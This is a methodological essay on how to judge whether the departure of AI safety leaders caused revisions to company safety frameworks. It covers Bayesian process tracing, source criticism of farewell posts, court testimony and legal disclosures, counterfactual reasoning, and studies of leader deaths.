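They also thought Zaks had exaggerated how much work the method requires. Three explanations need only two comparisons, because the third follows from them, and n explanations need n − 1. Zaks had worried that a researcher who thinks of a new explanation halfway through might count the old evidence twice. They answer that the researcher should return to the priors from before any evidence and then assess all of it under the new explanation too. This is correct under the rules of probability, but the researcher still has to do the reassessment.

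In the rejoinder, Zaks (2022), in *Return to the Scene of the Crime*, granted that separating causes from explanations was an important clarification, and then tried the method on the murder. The police find the body at 8:15 pm in Echo Park, Los Angeles. A witness saw Adam's car nearby that night. A credit card receipt places Bertrand at a distant restaurant at 7:45. In a voicemail, Bertrand had asked the victim to deliver some papers near the scene by 7:30. Zaks started with equal priors and chose these likelihoods, following Bennett and colleagues' reasoning where possible:

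| Evidence | Adam alone | Bertrand alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam's car near the scene | 0.65 | 0.1 | 0.65 |
| Bertrand's restaurant receipt | 0.14 | 0.005 | 0.14 |
| Bertrand's voicemail | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Probability after the evidence | 7.7% | 0.08% | 92.2% |

The calculation makes a conspiracy 92% likely, although no evidence links the two men to each other or places either of them at the killing. Zaks, who is trained in Bayesian statistics, followed the published advice and still had little confidence in the result. The numbers were also hard to choose. If Adam acted alone, the chance of the receipt is the chance that Bertrand would eat at that restaurant that evening. If Bertrand acted alone, it depends on whether he lent someone his card to create an alibi, and Zaks found no advice on what to do in such cases.

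Ordinary probability theory can account for the alibi. Suppose there is a 10% chance that Bertrand would have lent out his card, and that the receipt was certain to exist if he did. Averaging over the two possibilities raises the likelihood of the receipt from 0.005 to about 0.10. The probability that he acted alone then rises from 0.08% to 1.7%, so the worry about the alibi was reasonable but changes the conclusion little.

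The 92% depends on two weak assumptions. The first is the equal prior, since a conspiracy between men with no known connection should start well below a third. If it starts at 2%, with the rest split equally, Adam acting alone becomes the leading explanation at 67%. The second is the likelihood assigned to the voicemail, the only evidence that separates a conspiracy from Adam acting alone. If Bertrand often sent the victim on such errands, the voicemail might have a probability of 0.3 under the hypothesis that Adam acted alone, and with equal priors the probability of a conspiracy falls to 67%.

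So the mistake isn't in the rule itself, but this only partly answers Zaks. Fairfield and Charman had called equal priors a reasonable option, and nobody could tell from the calculation that they were unreasonable here. Zaks also fears that reviewers, who mostly know the subject better than the statistics, won't catch such mistakes. A later book by Fairfield and Charman gives much fuller guidance, with extensive worked examples and advice on building rival explanations that are neither too simple nor too complex.

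An analyst who studies a safety framework could easily repeat the Echo Park mistake. The hypothesis "Executives planned both the exit and the revision" describes a kind of conspiracy, and it will fit almost any evidence because the analyst made it up to fit. Its prior should reflect how often companies plan such things, and a search that finds no contact between the people who arranged the exit and those who drafted the policy should count against it.

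### Deriving likelihoods from a causal model

So far, each likelihood has come from someone's judgement about a single piece of evidence. In *Causal models for qualitative and mixed methods inference*, Humphreys and Jacobs instead derive likelihoods from general assumptions about how causes work.

Malawi, for example, had high inequality and became a democracy in 1994. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether inequality led to democracy there, and finds that mass protests took place. How to interpret that finding depends on the researcher's theory. If inequality usually provokes protest, and protest usually wins concessions, the finding supports the claim that inequality led to democracy. If inequality usually makes protest harder, and protest usually provokes repression, an absence of protest would have supported the claim instead.

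Humphreys and Jacobs list every way a case might respond to the causes and give each a probability. They discard those that don't fit the evidence, then find the share of the rest in which the cause made the difference.

Here is an invented model of that kind for a safety clause. At half of companies, someone formally reopens the clause only if the safety leader leaves. At a quarter someone reopens it either way, and at a quarter nobody ever does. Separately, half of companies drop the clause only if someone reopens it, a quarter drop it regardless, and a quarter always keep it. If these two features are independent, the companies divide into sixteen equal shares. Ten of those shares would drop the clause after the leader left. Four of the ten would have kept it if the leader had stayed, so the probability that the departure caused the change is 40%.

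A record that someone reopened the clause would rule out one more share and raise the probability to four in nine, or 44%. If the researcher shows that nobody reopened it, the probability falls to zero. This is therefore a hoop test, with a likelihood ratio of 1.2 for passing. Both the type of test and the ratio follow from the model.

The analyst still needs a basis for the assumptions. In one of Humphreys and Jacobs's demonstrations, three clues leave the probability of a causal effect at exactly 25% until the analyst adds assumptions such as the direction of each effect. Fairfield and Charman find this approach cumbersome for explaining a single case. AI companies have also made too few revisions to estimate the shares from data. But a critic can see which assumption to dispute. Someone who thinks that half of companies would reopen the clause anyway, and only a quarter would wait for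 the leader to go, can swap those two numbers, which lowers the 40% to 20%.

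## Judging the sources: farewell posts, company statements, leaks and court records

Most evidence about a departure is something a person wrote or said, so its likelihood depends on why they said it. If they would have made the same statement whatever caused the policy change, its likelihood ratio is 1, even if the statement is sincere. To estimate the ratio, a researcher needs to know who made the statement, when, and for what audience, and what that person would have said if the departure had not affected the policy.

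### Farewell posts

Jan Leike posted his reasons for leaving OpenAI in May 2024, within days of resigning. He wrote that the company had put products ahead of safety, that he had long disagreed with its leaders about its priorities, and that his team had struggled to get computing power. Fortune later reported that the team never received the 20% of OpenAI's computing power that the company had promised it, which supports the last complaint. But Leike named no clause of the Preparedness Framework, and he would very likely have written the same post if his exit had no effect on any policy. Farewell posts are also written too early to report what a departure caused.

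Miles Brundage was much milder when he resigned in October 2024. He wrote that he wanted to publish more freely and work independently, and that he had already told executives and the board much of what he thought OpenAI should do. He may have meant this last remark literally, though some readers took it to mean that executives had stopped listening. He also said that neither OpenAI nor any other leading lab was ready for the technology it was building, but that he didn't think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial.

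Brundage had reasons to keep his farewell post polite. OpenAI had offered to support his later work, and he told colleagues that the company needed people who cared about its mission. A bitter post might have driven those people away. We would therefore expect a mild post from him whether or not he had lost an argument over policy.

The practical details in such a post can be more useful than the stated reasons for leaving. Brundage told colleagues that Friday would be his last day on Slack, that most of his team would join other teams, and that he was transferring some projects to Joshua Achiam's new Mission Alignment team. He had little reason to distort this, and his colleagues would have noticed mistakes. These details help establish when he lost access to internal discussions and who took over his work.

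### Company statements and California's justification rule

Communications staff and lawyers usually write a company's announcements with customers, investors and regulators in mind, so it means little when an announcement leaves out a departure. The spokesperson's remark that Candela had been closely involved in preparing the 2025 framework deserves a little more weight than OpenAI's general reasons for the revision, because it is a specific claim that anyone who worked on the drafts could contradict. However, current employees seldom contradict their company's spokesperson.

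The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) gives companies another reason to be accurate. It requires them to justify material changes and forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. A false justification could therefore be illegal unless it was reasonable and made in good faith, but a true, incomplete one probably wouldn't be. Only the attorney general can sue, for at most $1 million per violation, which is trivial for OpenAI, worth $852 billion according to KTVU's *Live updates*. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

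The rule may also not cover the policies that matter most here. Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with the law before it took effect on 1 January 2026, and said its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary. OpenAI likewise keeps its Frontier Governance Framework separate from its Preparedness Framework. If the duty to explain changes applies only to the compliance documents, either company could drop a clause from its main policy without having to explain why under California law. The attorney general could dispute that reading, because the law defines a framework broadly enough to describe the main policies too.

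So in 2026 the law has given researchers new documents to compare, but not necessarily official reasons for changes to the older ones. Anthropic published its reasons for rewriting the Responsible Scaling Policy that February. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the main reason was that a company slowing down alone would fall behind, though accounts of Anthropic's motives conflict. Anthropic calls the policy voluntary, so its published reasons are poor evidence that the legal rule works.

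A company can remove trade secrets and security details from what it publishes under the law, but it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, and keep the full text for five years. These requirements may help later researchers, and they mean a court could still obtain the full text.

### Changelogs and archived versions

Archived versions of a policy show what changed, which a researcher has to know before asking why. Anthropic (2026) lists the versions of its policy with their effective dates and, for several of them, provides redlines, which are copies that mark each insertion and deletion. With a redline, the researcher doesn't have to rely on the company's summary of the changes. But a redline would look the same whatever caused the revision, so it can't support one cause over another.

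Anthropic called version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025, a minor revision that amended a footnote. The footnote listed attackers that the company's ASL-3 security standard, a set of protections for its more capable models, did not have to stop. Previously, the only insiders on that list were highly sophisticated ones working for a state. The new footnote listed sophisticated insiders in general, as well as any insider whom a state had compromised. Someone who read only Anthropic's description of the revision as "minor" might not realise that the commitment had become narrower.

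Changelogs can also contain causal claims that outsiders can check. Anthropic attributed two clarifications in version 3.1 to readers' comments on version 3.0. If that is right, readers should have commented on those passages between 24 February and 2 April 2026. Version 3.0 is harder to study because Anthropic rewrote the whole policy. The version list has no redline, so a researcher has to match the old and new clauses by hand.

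Automatic archives make different mistakes, such as recording a change that never happened. The tracker ConductAtlas recorded a change to OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework on 5 September 2026. ConductAtlas' *Artifact of a Superseded Extractor* (2026) withdrew that record on 8 October, after newer software found the same text in both saved copies. The old software had mistaken page elements such as titles and menus for part of the document. Until the withdrawal, anyone who trusted the record might have wondered why OpenAI had published no justification for the change.

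### Leaked memos and unnamed staff

When reporters describe an internal memo, readers see only what the reporters selected, and the memo's author was usually selective too. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) reports that the New Yorker drew on memos about OpenAI's chief executive by staff including Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei, who later founded rival companies. People compile such memos to persuade. An agenda or an access log may be better evidence about a policy clause because nobody wrote it to win an argument about that clause.

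Unnamed sources risk less than named ones, whether they tell the truth or exaggerate. A former senior employee told Obsolete that only Aleksander Mądry had any power in a safety role. If that is true, Candela had no power, so moving Candela can't have removed an obstacle to the 2025 revision, even though the remark seems to support the idea that safety leaders' departures matter. Before relying on the remark, a researcher should find out whether this person saw Candela at work or left before Candela took over.

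A company may also flatly deny what unnamed sources say, as OpenAI did when the Financial Times reported the end of its Preparedness team. Outsiders then need a document or a named witness to judge which account is right.

### What Musk v. Altman put on the record

Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI, sued the company and its leaders, accusing them of betraying its charitable mission. The three-week trial in 2026 exposed private messages, emails and a journal kept by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. KTVU reported that the advisory jury sided with OpenAI and that the judge adopted the verdict and dismissed Musk's claims. The verdict doesn't establish whether any particular witness was right about safety.

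*Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* (Peters, 2026) reports testimony from Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, about the Deployment Safety Board, which reviewed the company's models before release. Murati said Altman had told her that the legal department had decided a new model didn't need to go through the board. She checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as its general counsel, found that his account differed from Altman's, and made sure the board reviewed the model.

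Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, testified that Microsoft had deployed a version of GPT-4 in India before the safety board evaluated it, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. She thought the model posed no great risk but that the company needed to set a strong precedent. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* adds that Altman didn't tell OpenAI's directors about the test in India. In a separate incident in winter 2022, he told them that a joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three changes to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that it had approved only one.

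These episodes help us judge whether one person's objection can change a safety decision. Murati's account suggests it can, although she was describing her own success and was more senior than a head of preparedness. The Indian deployment suggests safety staff could be unable to enforce a review even before the departures that began in May 2024. But Murati, Campbell and Sutskever all left in 2024, so none of them could describe the final drafting of the April 2025 framework first-hand.

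Witnesses under oath can also misremember dates. According to Piedmont Exedra, a local news site, Campbell learned at the end of 2024 that OpenAI would dissolve its AGI Readiness team and disband Superalignment. OpenAI had already dissolved Superalignment in May 2024. Either Campbell or the reporter may have confused the two events, so a researcher should take the dates from announcements made at the time.

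### Sutskever's memo and his deposition

Before OpenAI's board voted to remove Altman in November 2023, Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo about him for the independent directors. In one section, he accuses Altman of lying to Murati about Kwon's opinion on the safety board. Sutskever therefore seems to be a second witness confirming Murati's story.

The *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, from 1 October 2025, shows that Sutskever's knowledge of the matter was secondhand. Questioned by OpenAI's lawyer, he said that all the screenshots in that section had come from Murati. He had not spoken to Kwon about the matter, and he didn't know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the board. When the lawyer asked whether Altman had supported or opposed a review, he answered, "In hindsight, I realize that I didn't know it." He said secondhand knowledge was useful only as an invitation to investigate further.

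The deposition therefore showed where the memo's claims came from, which a reader of the memo could easily have got wrong. The memo is still useful because it was written earlier. By 2026 Murati ran a competing AI company and might have benefited from making OpenAI look bad, but the screenshots were already in the 2023 memo, so she can't have invented the story to help that company. The early date rules out only that motive, since she already had complaints about Altman's management in 2023.

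A transcript can also correct the impression a headline leaves. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) suggests a long investigation. In his earlier deposition, Sutskever said he had considered Altman's removal for at least a year, but that "planning" was the wrong word because it hadn't been feasible. He collected the screenshots after one or more directors asked for them.

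### Count witnesses, not articles

Many articles covered Murati's testimony. Futurism's *Under Oath* repeated what she had reportedly told the lawyers, and *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her* relied on The Verge, which had published Peters's report. These three articles and Sutskever's memo all depend on Murati for what Altman told her, so all four are wrong if she misunderstood him.

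A researcher should trace each report to the person who saw the event and count that person once. Kwon's account of the conversation would be a separate observation, and so would a message the legal department wrote that week.

### Silence counts only if someone would have spoken

Until May 2024, a safety leader's failure to criticise OpenAI on leaving was poor evidence that there had been no dispute. The day after Leike left, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that the company had required departing employees to sign lifelong non-disparagement and non-disclosure agreements or lose their vested equity, which was often most of their pay. The agreements also barred them from acknowledging that the agreements existed. OpenAI had used such terms since at least 2019, and they became public because Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign.

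A departing leader's silence is weaker evidence that there was no fight over a policy if speaking out would cost them their equity. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a leader who lost a fight over a clause would say so publicly 60% of the time if free to speak, but only 5% of the time if it would cost them their equity. Suppose also that a leader who had no such fight would claim one 1% of the time in either case. If we start with a 50% probability that there was a fight, silence lowers it to 29% when the leader is free to speak, but only to 49% when their equity is at stake.

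Later in May 2024, OpenAI removed the non-disparagement terms from its standard exit papers. It told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, and it released them from their promises not to criticise the company unless the promises were mutual. Silence from people who left after that is more informative, but they may still have to keep company information confidential, own OpenAI shares or want to work with former colleagues. Candela's silence is even weaker evidence, because Candela moved to another job at OpenAI and few employees publicly criticise their employer.

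California's SB 53 bars companies from using contracts to stop certain safety staff from reporting catastrophic dangers or violations of the law to the attorney general, federal authorities or suitable people inside the company. The protection doesn't cover disclosures to journalists. Staff reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and the attorney general's anonymised summaries begin only in 2027, so an employee could have made a report months ago without the public knowing. And a company that openly loosens a policy clause may not have broken any law, so the employee might have nothing to report.

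In *Process Tracing and the Problem of Missing Data*, Gonzalez-Ocantos and LaPorte (2021) advise researchers to examine how the people involved decided whether to leave traces of their actions and motives. Sutskever sent his memo as a disappearing email because he feared a leak, and kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to end the discussions. When people behave like this, the lack of any record of a dispute is weak evidence that there was none.

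Court records have gaps for other reasons. ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* quotes the judge telling the lawyers that the trial was not about the safety risks of AI. They therefore had little reason to ask how OpenAI revised its framework. Lawyers may also not request every relevant document. Sutskever said in his deposition that he had written a second memo, about Brockman, and that his lawyers had a copy. His lawyer said Musk's side had known about it and never requested it.

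The absence of a comment would be much stronger evidence if OpenAI gave a court every comment on the drafts of the 2025 framework. If Candela had commented on dozens of clauses but never on the persuasion clause, it would be hard to argue that Candela had been protecting it.

### Weigh statements by the speaker's interests

A motive to mislead makes a statement less informative because the speaker might have made it even if it were false, but the motive doesn't show that the statement is false. A denial from OpenAI is therefore weak evidence that something didn't happen, but it is not evidence that it did. According to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*, OpenAI argued that Musk was trying to undermine a competitor to his own AI company. Even if he was, his allegations could still be correct.

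Statements against the speaker's interest deserve more weight if the speaker knows the subject. Under questioning by OpenAI's lawyers, Campbell conceded that OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of Musk's company, xAI, although the rest of her testimony criticised OpenAI. She offered the comparison only as a "speculative opinion", so it is better evidence of her candour than of xAI's approach to safety.

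It isn't always clear how a witness's interests bias his testimony. Sutskever's admission that he relied on secondhand knowledge is credible because it undermined his own memo. But he still had a stake in OpenAI that had grown in value since he left, and he thought the company was probably paying his lawyers, so he also had a reason to soften his accusations. The same interests may have shaped his explanation for leaving, which was that he had a big new vision better suited to a new company. His statement in the deposition that he had never spoken to Kwon is more convincing, because Kwon could contradict him if it were false.

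Companies can also benefit from admitting small faults. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed several lapses under its first policy, including a set of evaluations that it finished three days late. The admission was mildly embarrassing, which makes it good evidence that the evaluations were late. But Anthropic concluded that its policies needed more flexibility, and the new version extended the interval between evaluations to six months. The admission is much weaker evidence that the late evaluations were why Anthropic relaxed the schedule.

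For the 2025 revision, the most valuable statement would be an OpenAI executive's admission that the company had waited for Candela to go before dropping persuasion. If Candela acknowledged that dropping it was Candela's own idea, that would be strong evidence that the departure didn't cause the change, especially if Candela said so after leaving OpenAI, with no job there to protect.

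## Asking what would have happened had the person stayed

The strongest of the five claims is that the clause would have survived had the safety leader stayed. Emails, minutes and testimony can only show what happened inside the company, so a researcher has to compare the real company with an imagined one in which the leader stayed.

Many historians dislike counterfactual reasoning. Levy (2015) recounts in *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis* that E. H. Carr thought it an entertaining parlour game, too speculative and self-serving to explain anything. The worry is fair, because a critic of an AI company can easily imagine that the safety leader would have saved the clause, and the company's lawyers can just as easily imagine that it would have been removed anyway.

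Fearon (1991), in *Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science*, argues that researchers with few cases need counterfactuals. Degrees of freedom equal the number of cases, minus the number of possible causes, minus one. One company and one possible cause give −1, which is too few to support any causal conclusion. The researcher therefore has to add cases, either real ones from other companies or an imagined one in which nobody left. Comparing real companies also relies on a counterfactual. It assumes that if different companies had lost their safety leaders, their other circumstances would not have differed systematically. Random assignment makes that true in an experiment, but in other studies the assumption is itself a claim about events that never happened.

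### The nearest possible company

The philosopher David Lewis published the best-known counterfactual account of causation in 1973. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) explains, it relies on possible worlds, which are complete ways things might have been. "If A had happened, C would have happened" is true if some world with both A and C is closer to ours than any world with A but without C. Closer worlds match ours in more of their facts and break fewer laws of nature. To test whether a departure caused a policy change, we consider the versions of the company in which the leader stayed that differ least from the real one, and check whether their policies still contain the clause.

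Lewis also keeps the past as it was until just before the imagined change. Suppose executives decided in January to shrink safety work, and that decision caused both the leader's departure in March and the clause's removal in April. If we imagine that the leader stayed, the January decision remains in place and the clause is still removed. We therefore conclude, correctly, that the departure didn't cause the removal, since both had a common cause. Lewis doesn't allow us to argue that if the leader had stayed, the executives can't have made their January decision and so the clause would have survived. He calls this backtracking.

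Companies are rarely predictable enough to say for certain what would have happened had the leader stayed. Under Lewis's counterfactual account of chancy events, the deletion depended on the departure if the deletion would have been much less likely had the leader stayed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company has an 80% chance of dropping a clause if the leader leaves and a 30% chance if the leader stays. Of 100 such companies that lost their leader, 80 would drop the clause, and 30 of those would have dropped it anyway. For a company that did drop it, the chance that the clause would have survived had the leader stayed is therefore 50 in 80, or about 63%. This assumes that no company would drop the clause only if the leader stayed, which could be wrong if the leader wanted it gone.

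### When the imagined change isn't small

What would have happened had the leader stayed depends on how the leader came to stay. Virmajoki (2020), in *Squeezing Water out of Stones*, illustrates the point by asking what he would have eaten for breakfast if there had been no oatmeal, which is what he actually ate. If his children had finished the oatmeal, he would have eaten bread. If he hadn't gone shopping, there would probably have been no bread either.

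| Why the leader stays | What else is different | Use in judging the real departure |
|---|---|---|
| Another employer withdraws a job offer | Very little, though the leader still wants to go | Good |
| Executives give the safety team the computing power it asked for | Executives who value safety work more | Poor, because the clause might survive for that reason alone |
| Executives call off a reorganisation | Reporting lines, and perhaps who drafts the framework | Poor |
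| The leader stops objecting to the new text | The clause has lost its defender anyway | Poor, because the clause goes although the leader stayed |

A company whose safety leader stayed may well have had executives with different priorities. Suppose that in 70% of the likely versions of the company in which the leader stayed, the executives were keener on safety and the clause had a 90% chance of surviving. In the other 30%, only the leader's own plans were different, and the clause had a 20% chance. The average is 69%, but most of that comes from the versions with keener executives, and the clause has only a 20% chance if the leader's decision to stay is the only change.

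Virmajoki thinks this problem is mostly a confusion between two questions: what would have followed if X had been different, and what would have followed in the most likely circumstances in which X was different. If we want to know the effect of missing oatmeal, we should simply imagine it gone from the cupboard. This approach works well for a leader who resigned for private reasons, but badly for one whom executives removed. For the removed leader, we have to imagine either executives who wanted something else or a leader who stayed without their confidence and whose objections probably wouldn't have prevented the policy change.

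Fearon's view is that the question is worth asking even if, as a company might reply, the leader was always going to leave. The test is whether the imagined change is *cotenable* with the rest of the argument, meaning that the other facts the argument relies on could still have been true. An objector has to name something else that would have been different had the leader stayed and would have affected the clause. Fearon expects small causes, such as a particular decision, to pass this test more often than big ones such as nationalism, so "had the leader turned down the job offer" is a much safer starting point than "had the company cared more about safety".

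Executives' deliberations can show how much history we must change to imagine the safety leader staying. Levy holds that the closer decision-makers came to another choice, the less we have to change to imagine they made it. If executives split evenly over whether to move the leader, the change is small. It is much larger if they rejected keeping the leader because they thought the drawbacks were too great.

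### Rules for a disciplined guess

In 1996 the political scientists Philip Tetlock and Aaron Belkin proposed six criteria for judging counterfactuals: clarity, logical consistency, minimal rewriting of history, agreement with established theory, agreement with established statistics, and testable implications. Levy adopts most of them, merges a few and adds others, such as a preference for short-range predictions.

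Stating a counterfactual clearly can be harder than it seems. Levy points out that "if Franz Ferdinand had survived" could mean that the assassin missed, that he killed only the archduke's wife, or that nobody attacked at all, and Austria might have reacted differently to each. "If she had stayed" could also mean staying for another month or another two years, in the same post or as an adviser with no access to drafts. But too much detail is also a mistake, because each added detail makes the imagined case less likely.

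The assumptions must also be consistent with one another. The economic historian Robert Fogel estimated how America would have grown without railways, and assumed that other technologies, including the car, would have developed in their place. Jon Elster objected that a country able to build cars could have built railways. A claim about a departure can have the same flaw. A researcher might argue that the clause would have survived had the safety leader stayed, because the chief executive always listened to the leader, and also that the leader resigned because the chief executive never listened. These arguments could be reconciled only if the leader lost influence, and the researcher would then need to find out when. If it happened before the exit, the loss of influence is a better candidate for the cause of the policy change than the exit is.

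Levy admits that international relations has few validated laws, and accepts more limited generalisations and other kinds of evidence instead. The study of AI companies has even fewer laws, so a record of what executives intended to do if the leader kept objecting is especially useful. A message such as "If she blocks it again, we'll take it to the board" is evidence of what they would have done had she stayed.

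Tetlock and Belkin's last criterion is that a counterfactual should imply consequences we can check in the real world. If the leader's objections kept the clause in place, other clauses the leader defended should have survived earlier reviews more often than clauses nobody defended. Colleagues who disliked the clause might also have tried to change it while the leader was on leave. Virmajoki is more doubtful about such tests, since a prediction may fail only because a side assumption is wrong. For example, colleagues may have waited for the leader's return out of courtesy.

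A good counterfactual also has to be more plausible than competing ones. Frank Harvey concluded that Al Gore would probably have gone to war in Iraq if he had become president, although many people believe the United States would not have invaded in 2003 under Gore. A few disputed ballots in Florida would have been enough to make him president. Harvey studied the beliefs of Gore and his likely advisers, public opinion, the failures of American intelligence and Gore's probable dealings with Saddam Hussein. Others dispute his conclusion, but Levy praises the method. Most of the earlier debate had been about George W. Bush. Research on a departure can be just as lopsided if researchers study only the people who changed the clause, and not what the departed leader would have accepted in a negotiation.

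### If the clause was already doomed

Suppose the chief executive had decided to drop the clause and would have overruled the safety leader. The leader leaves first, and a committee approves the deletion without opposition. The clause would have been dropped even if the leader had stayed, so the strongest claim is false. But the deletion went unopposed because the leader had left.

Philosophers call it *pre-emption* when one cause produces an effect before a backup cause can. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, assassins A and B both aim at a dictator. A fires and kills him, and B, who sees A pull the trigger, doesn't shoot. A caused the death, although the dictator would have died anyway. Lewis's account gets this result by looking for a chain of events in which each depends on the one before. The bullet's flight depends on A's aiming, and the death depends on the bullet because B has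 given up by then, whereas no such chain connects B to the death.

The unopposed approval depends on the departure. The deletion depends on the approval if the chief executive had dropped the plan to step in, but not if that plan was still in place. So the departure may count as a cause in Lewis's sense even though the clause would have been deleted had the leader stayed. For anyone who wants to know whether safety leaders can protect policies, the chief executive's backup plan matters more, and it needs separate evidence. It would be enough to find a message, sent before the departure, in which the chief executive says the clause will be deleted whatever the leader thinks. Signs that executives were impatient with the clause would not be enough, because they might have been impatient for years without acting.

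### If the departure brought the change forward

The leader might instead have kept the clause in place until June, when the company planned to replace the whole framework. In that case, the departure would have brought the deletion forward to April. Whether that makes it a cause of the deletion depends partly on how we use the word "cause", and ordinary judgement is unreliable here. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett described a forest that would have burned in January but, because of rain in December, burned in February. He thought common sense would call the rain a cause of the delay but not of the fire. In another standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and breaks it. Most people say that Suzy's throw caused the bottle to shatter, although Billy's rock would otherwise have broken it moments later.

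A researcher can avoid this argument by claiming only that the departure affected when the policy changed. The timing matters a great deal if the company released its most capable model between April and June without a test that the clause required, but hardly at all if it released nothing.

Any claim that the clause would have stood if the leader had stayed needs an end date, because the time gained may be short even without a planned rewrite. Levy warns that later events can push history back onto its original course. Some accounts of the Vietnam War treat a Vietcong attack on the American base at Pleiku in 1965 as an important cause of escalation, but the national security adviser McGeorge Bundy remarked that "Pleikus are like streetcars", meaning that another always comes along. Proposals to drop an unpopular clause also keep coming. If each annual review had a 30% chance of removing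 the clause despite the leader's objections, the clause would have a 70% chance of surviving one review but only a 34% chance of surviving three. The leader might also have left a little later. OpenAI's heads of preparedness have left the post at a rate of about 0.9 a year since May 2024, and at that rate the chance of a full year without a departure is about 40%.

### If the leader was one of several obstacles

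Suppose a committee of five has to recommend any change, and three objections can block it. The safety leader, a lawyer and an engineer all object to dropping the clause. If only the safety leader leaves, and the replacement favours the change, it goes through. The change would have failed had the leader stayed, so the strongest claim is true.

Now suppose the lawyer leaves in the same month and another supporter of the change takes that seat too. If only the safety leader or only the lawyer had stayed, there would have been two objections, too few to keep the clause. Neither departure made a difference by itself, but together they removed the clause. This is *overdetermination*, as when two assassins shoot at the same moment and either bullet alone would have killed the victim. Lewis thought such cases were too unclear to test a theory of causation. The researcher should ask what would have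 happened if both people had stayed. If each departure is examined alone, each will seem irrelevant, and a reorganisation that removes several defenders at once will seem harmless.

Analysts can also give one departure too much credit. Suppose three people left one at a time over a year, and the clause would have survived if any one of them had stayed. News coverage will probably focus on the last to leave, because that exit came closest to the deletion, but the other two departures mattered just as much. Levy compares this to a dropped pass at the end of a football game, which follows many earlier plays that also explain the result.

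Paul Schroeder's work on the First World War suggests a way to handle several obstacles together. He asked how much would have had to be different for Europe to avoid war, rather than changing one event and predicting the rest. He concluded that too much would have had to change. A researcher could likewise list the smallest sets of changes that would have saved the clause. If the leader's staying would have been enough on its own, the strongest claim holds. If saving the clause would also have taken a different chief executive and a slower competitor, the departure was a small part of the explanation.

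### Departures that come close to an experiment

The most reliable way to avoid the problem of different executives is to find a leader who left for reasons unrelated to the organisation's plans. Economists call such exits *exogenous*, and the usual example is death.

Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, collected data on 1,108 national leaders in 130 countries between 1945 and 2000. Of these, 105 died in office. Jones and Olken excluded the 28 who were assassinated, because an assassination may be a response to conditions in the country. They also dropped some others because of data problems, which left 57 deaths from illness or accident. They compared economic growth in the five years before each death with growth in the five years after. If leaders didn't matter, growth should have changed no more than it usually does between five-year periods.

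The variance of changes in growth was 31% higher than normal after leaders died. This suggests that a leader one standard deviation better than average, or better than about five in six leaders, adds roughly 1.5 percentage points to growth each year. The effect disappeared, as it should have, in a test that treated the deaths as if they had come five or six years earlier. The average change was almost zero because growth rose after some deaths and fell after others.

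Jones and Olken found the effect on growth in autocracies but not in democracies, though their sample of democracies may have been too small to detect one. Inflation also changed after the deaths of autocrats but not of democratic leaders. A head of safety, who reports to a chief executive and has no veto, seems closer to a constrained democratic leader than to an autocrat. That is a reason to expect a smaller effect from losing a head of safety than from replacing a chief executive. The comparison is loose, however, because growth depends on millions of people, while a few executives can quickly rewrite a policy clause.

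*Good and Bad CEOs* (Jenter, Matveyev and Roth, 2023) identified 449 chief executives of American public companies who died between 1980 and 2012, 152 of them suddenly. After the sudden deaths, share prices fell by an average of 1.0% relative to expectations over four days, which was not statistically significant. But in a tenth of cases they fell by at least 13%, and in another tenth they rose by at least 11%. Prices tended to fall when the executive was under 59 and to rise when the executive was over 65. Profitability also changed little on average, but with unusually large changes in both directions. An average near zero is therefore weak evidence about the effect of any particular departure.

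Jenter and colleagues analysed the other 297 deaths separately because those executives had shown signs of ill health. Where the start of the illness was known, the median illness lasted 137 days. That gives a company time to plan, and the longer an illness lasts, the more staying in office becomes the executive's choice, which may depend on how the company is run.

*Managers with and without Style* (Fee, Hadlock and Pierce, 2013) has the most relevant result on policy changes. It found that company policies changed no more than usual after exogenous departures of chief executives, but abnormally much after other departures. Small (2011) posted a summary of an earlier version as *Managers Who Lack Style*. That version covered 8,615 firms from 1990 to 2007 and counted deaths, health problems and, in some analyses, natural retirements as exogenous. It found no abnormal changes in investment,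 borrowing or profitability after such exits. A big policy change after an ordinary departure may therefore reflect what the board wanted when it changed the leader. Jenter and colleagues did find unusually large changes in dividends and cash holdings after sudden deaths, so the question remains open. They suggest that studies which mix sudden deaths with long illnesses can miss such effects.

The disputes and reorganisations behind most exits from AI companies can also shape policy, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the exit itself. Even a person who leaves for a competitor may do so after losing an argument. A planned retirement is less likely to have this problem, but the person still picks the date and may do so in response to events that also affect policy.

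The exits that might qualify are those caused by a sudden death or accident, an acute illness, a family emergency, a refused visa, or a move abroad for a partner's job. The reason needs evidence from outside the company, such as a dated visa decision, because people also give "family reasons" when they have lost a dispute at work. Parental leave is also useful because a birth sets its approximate date and the leader usually comes back, so a researcher can compare what happened to the clause before, during and after the absence. But colleagues can anticipate the leave and may settle disputes early or postpone them.

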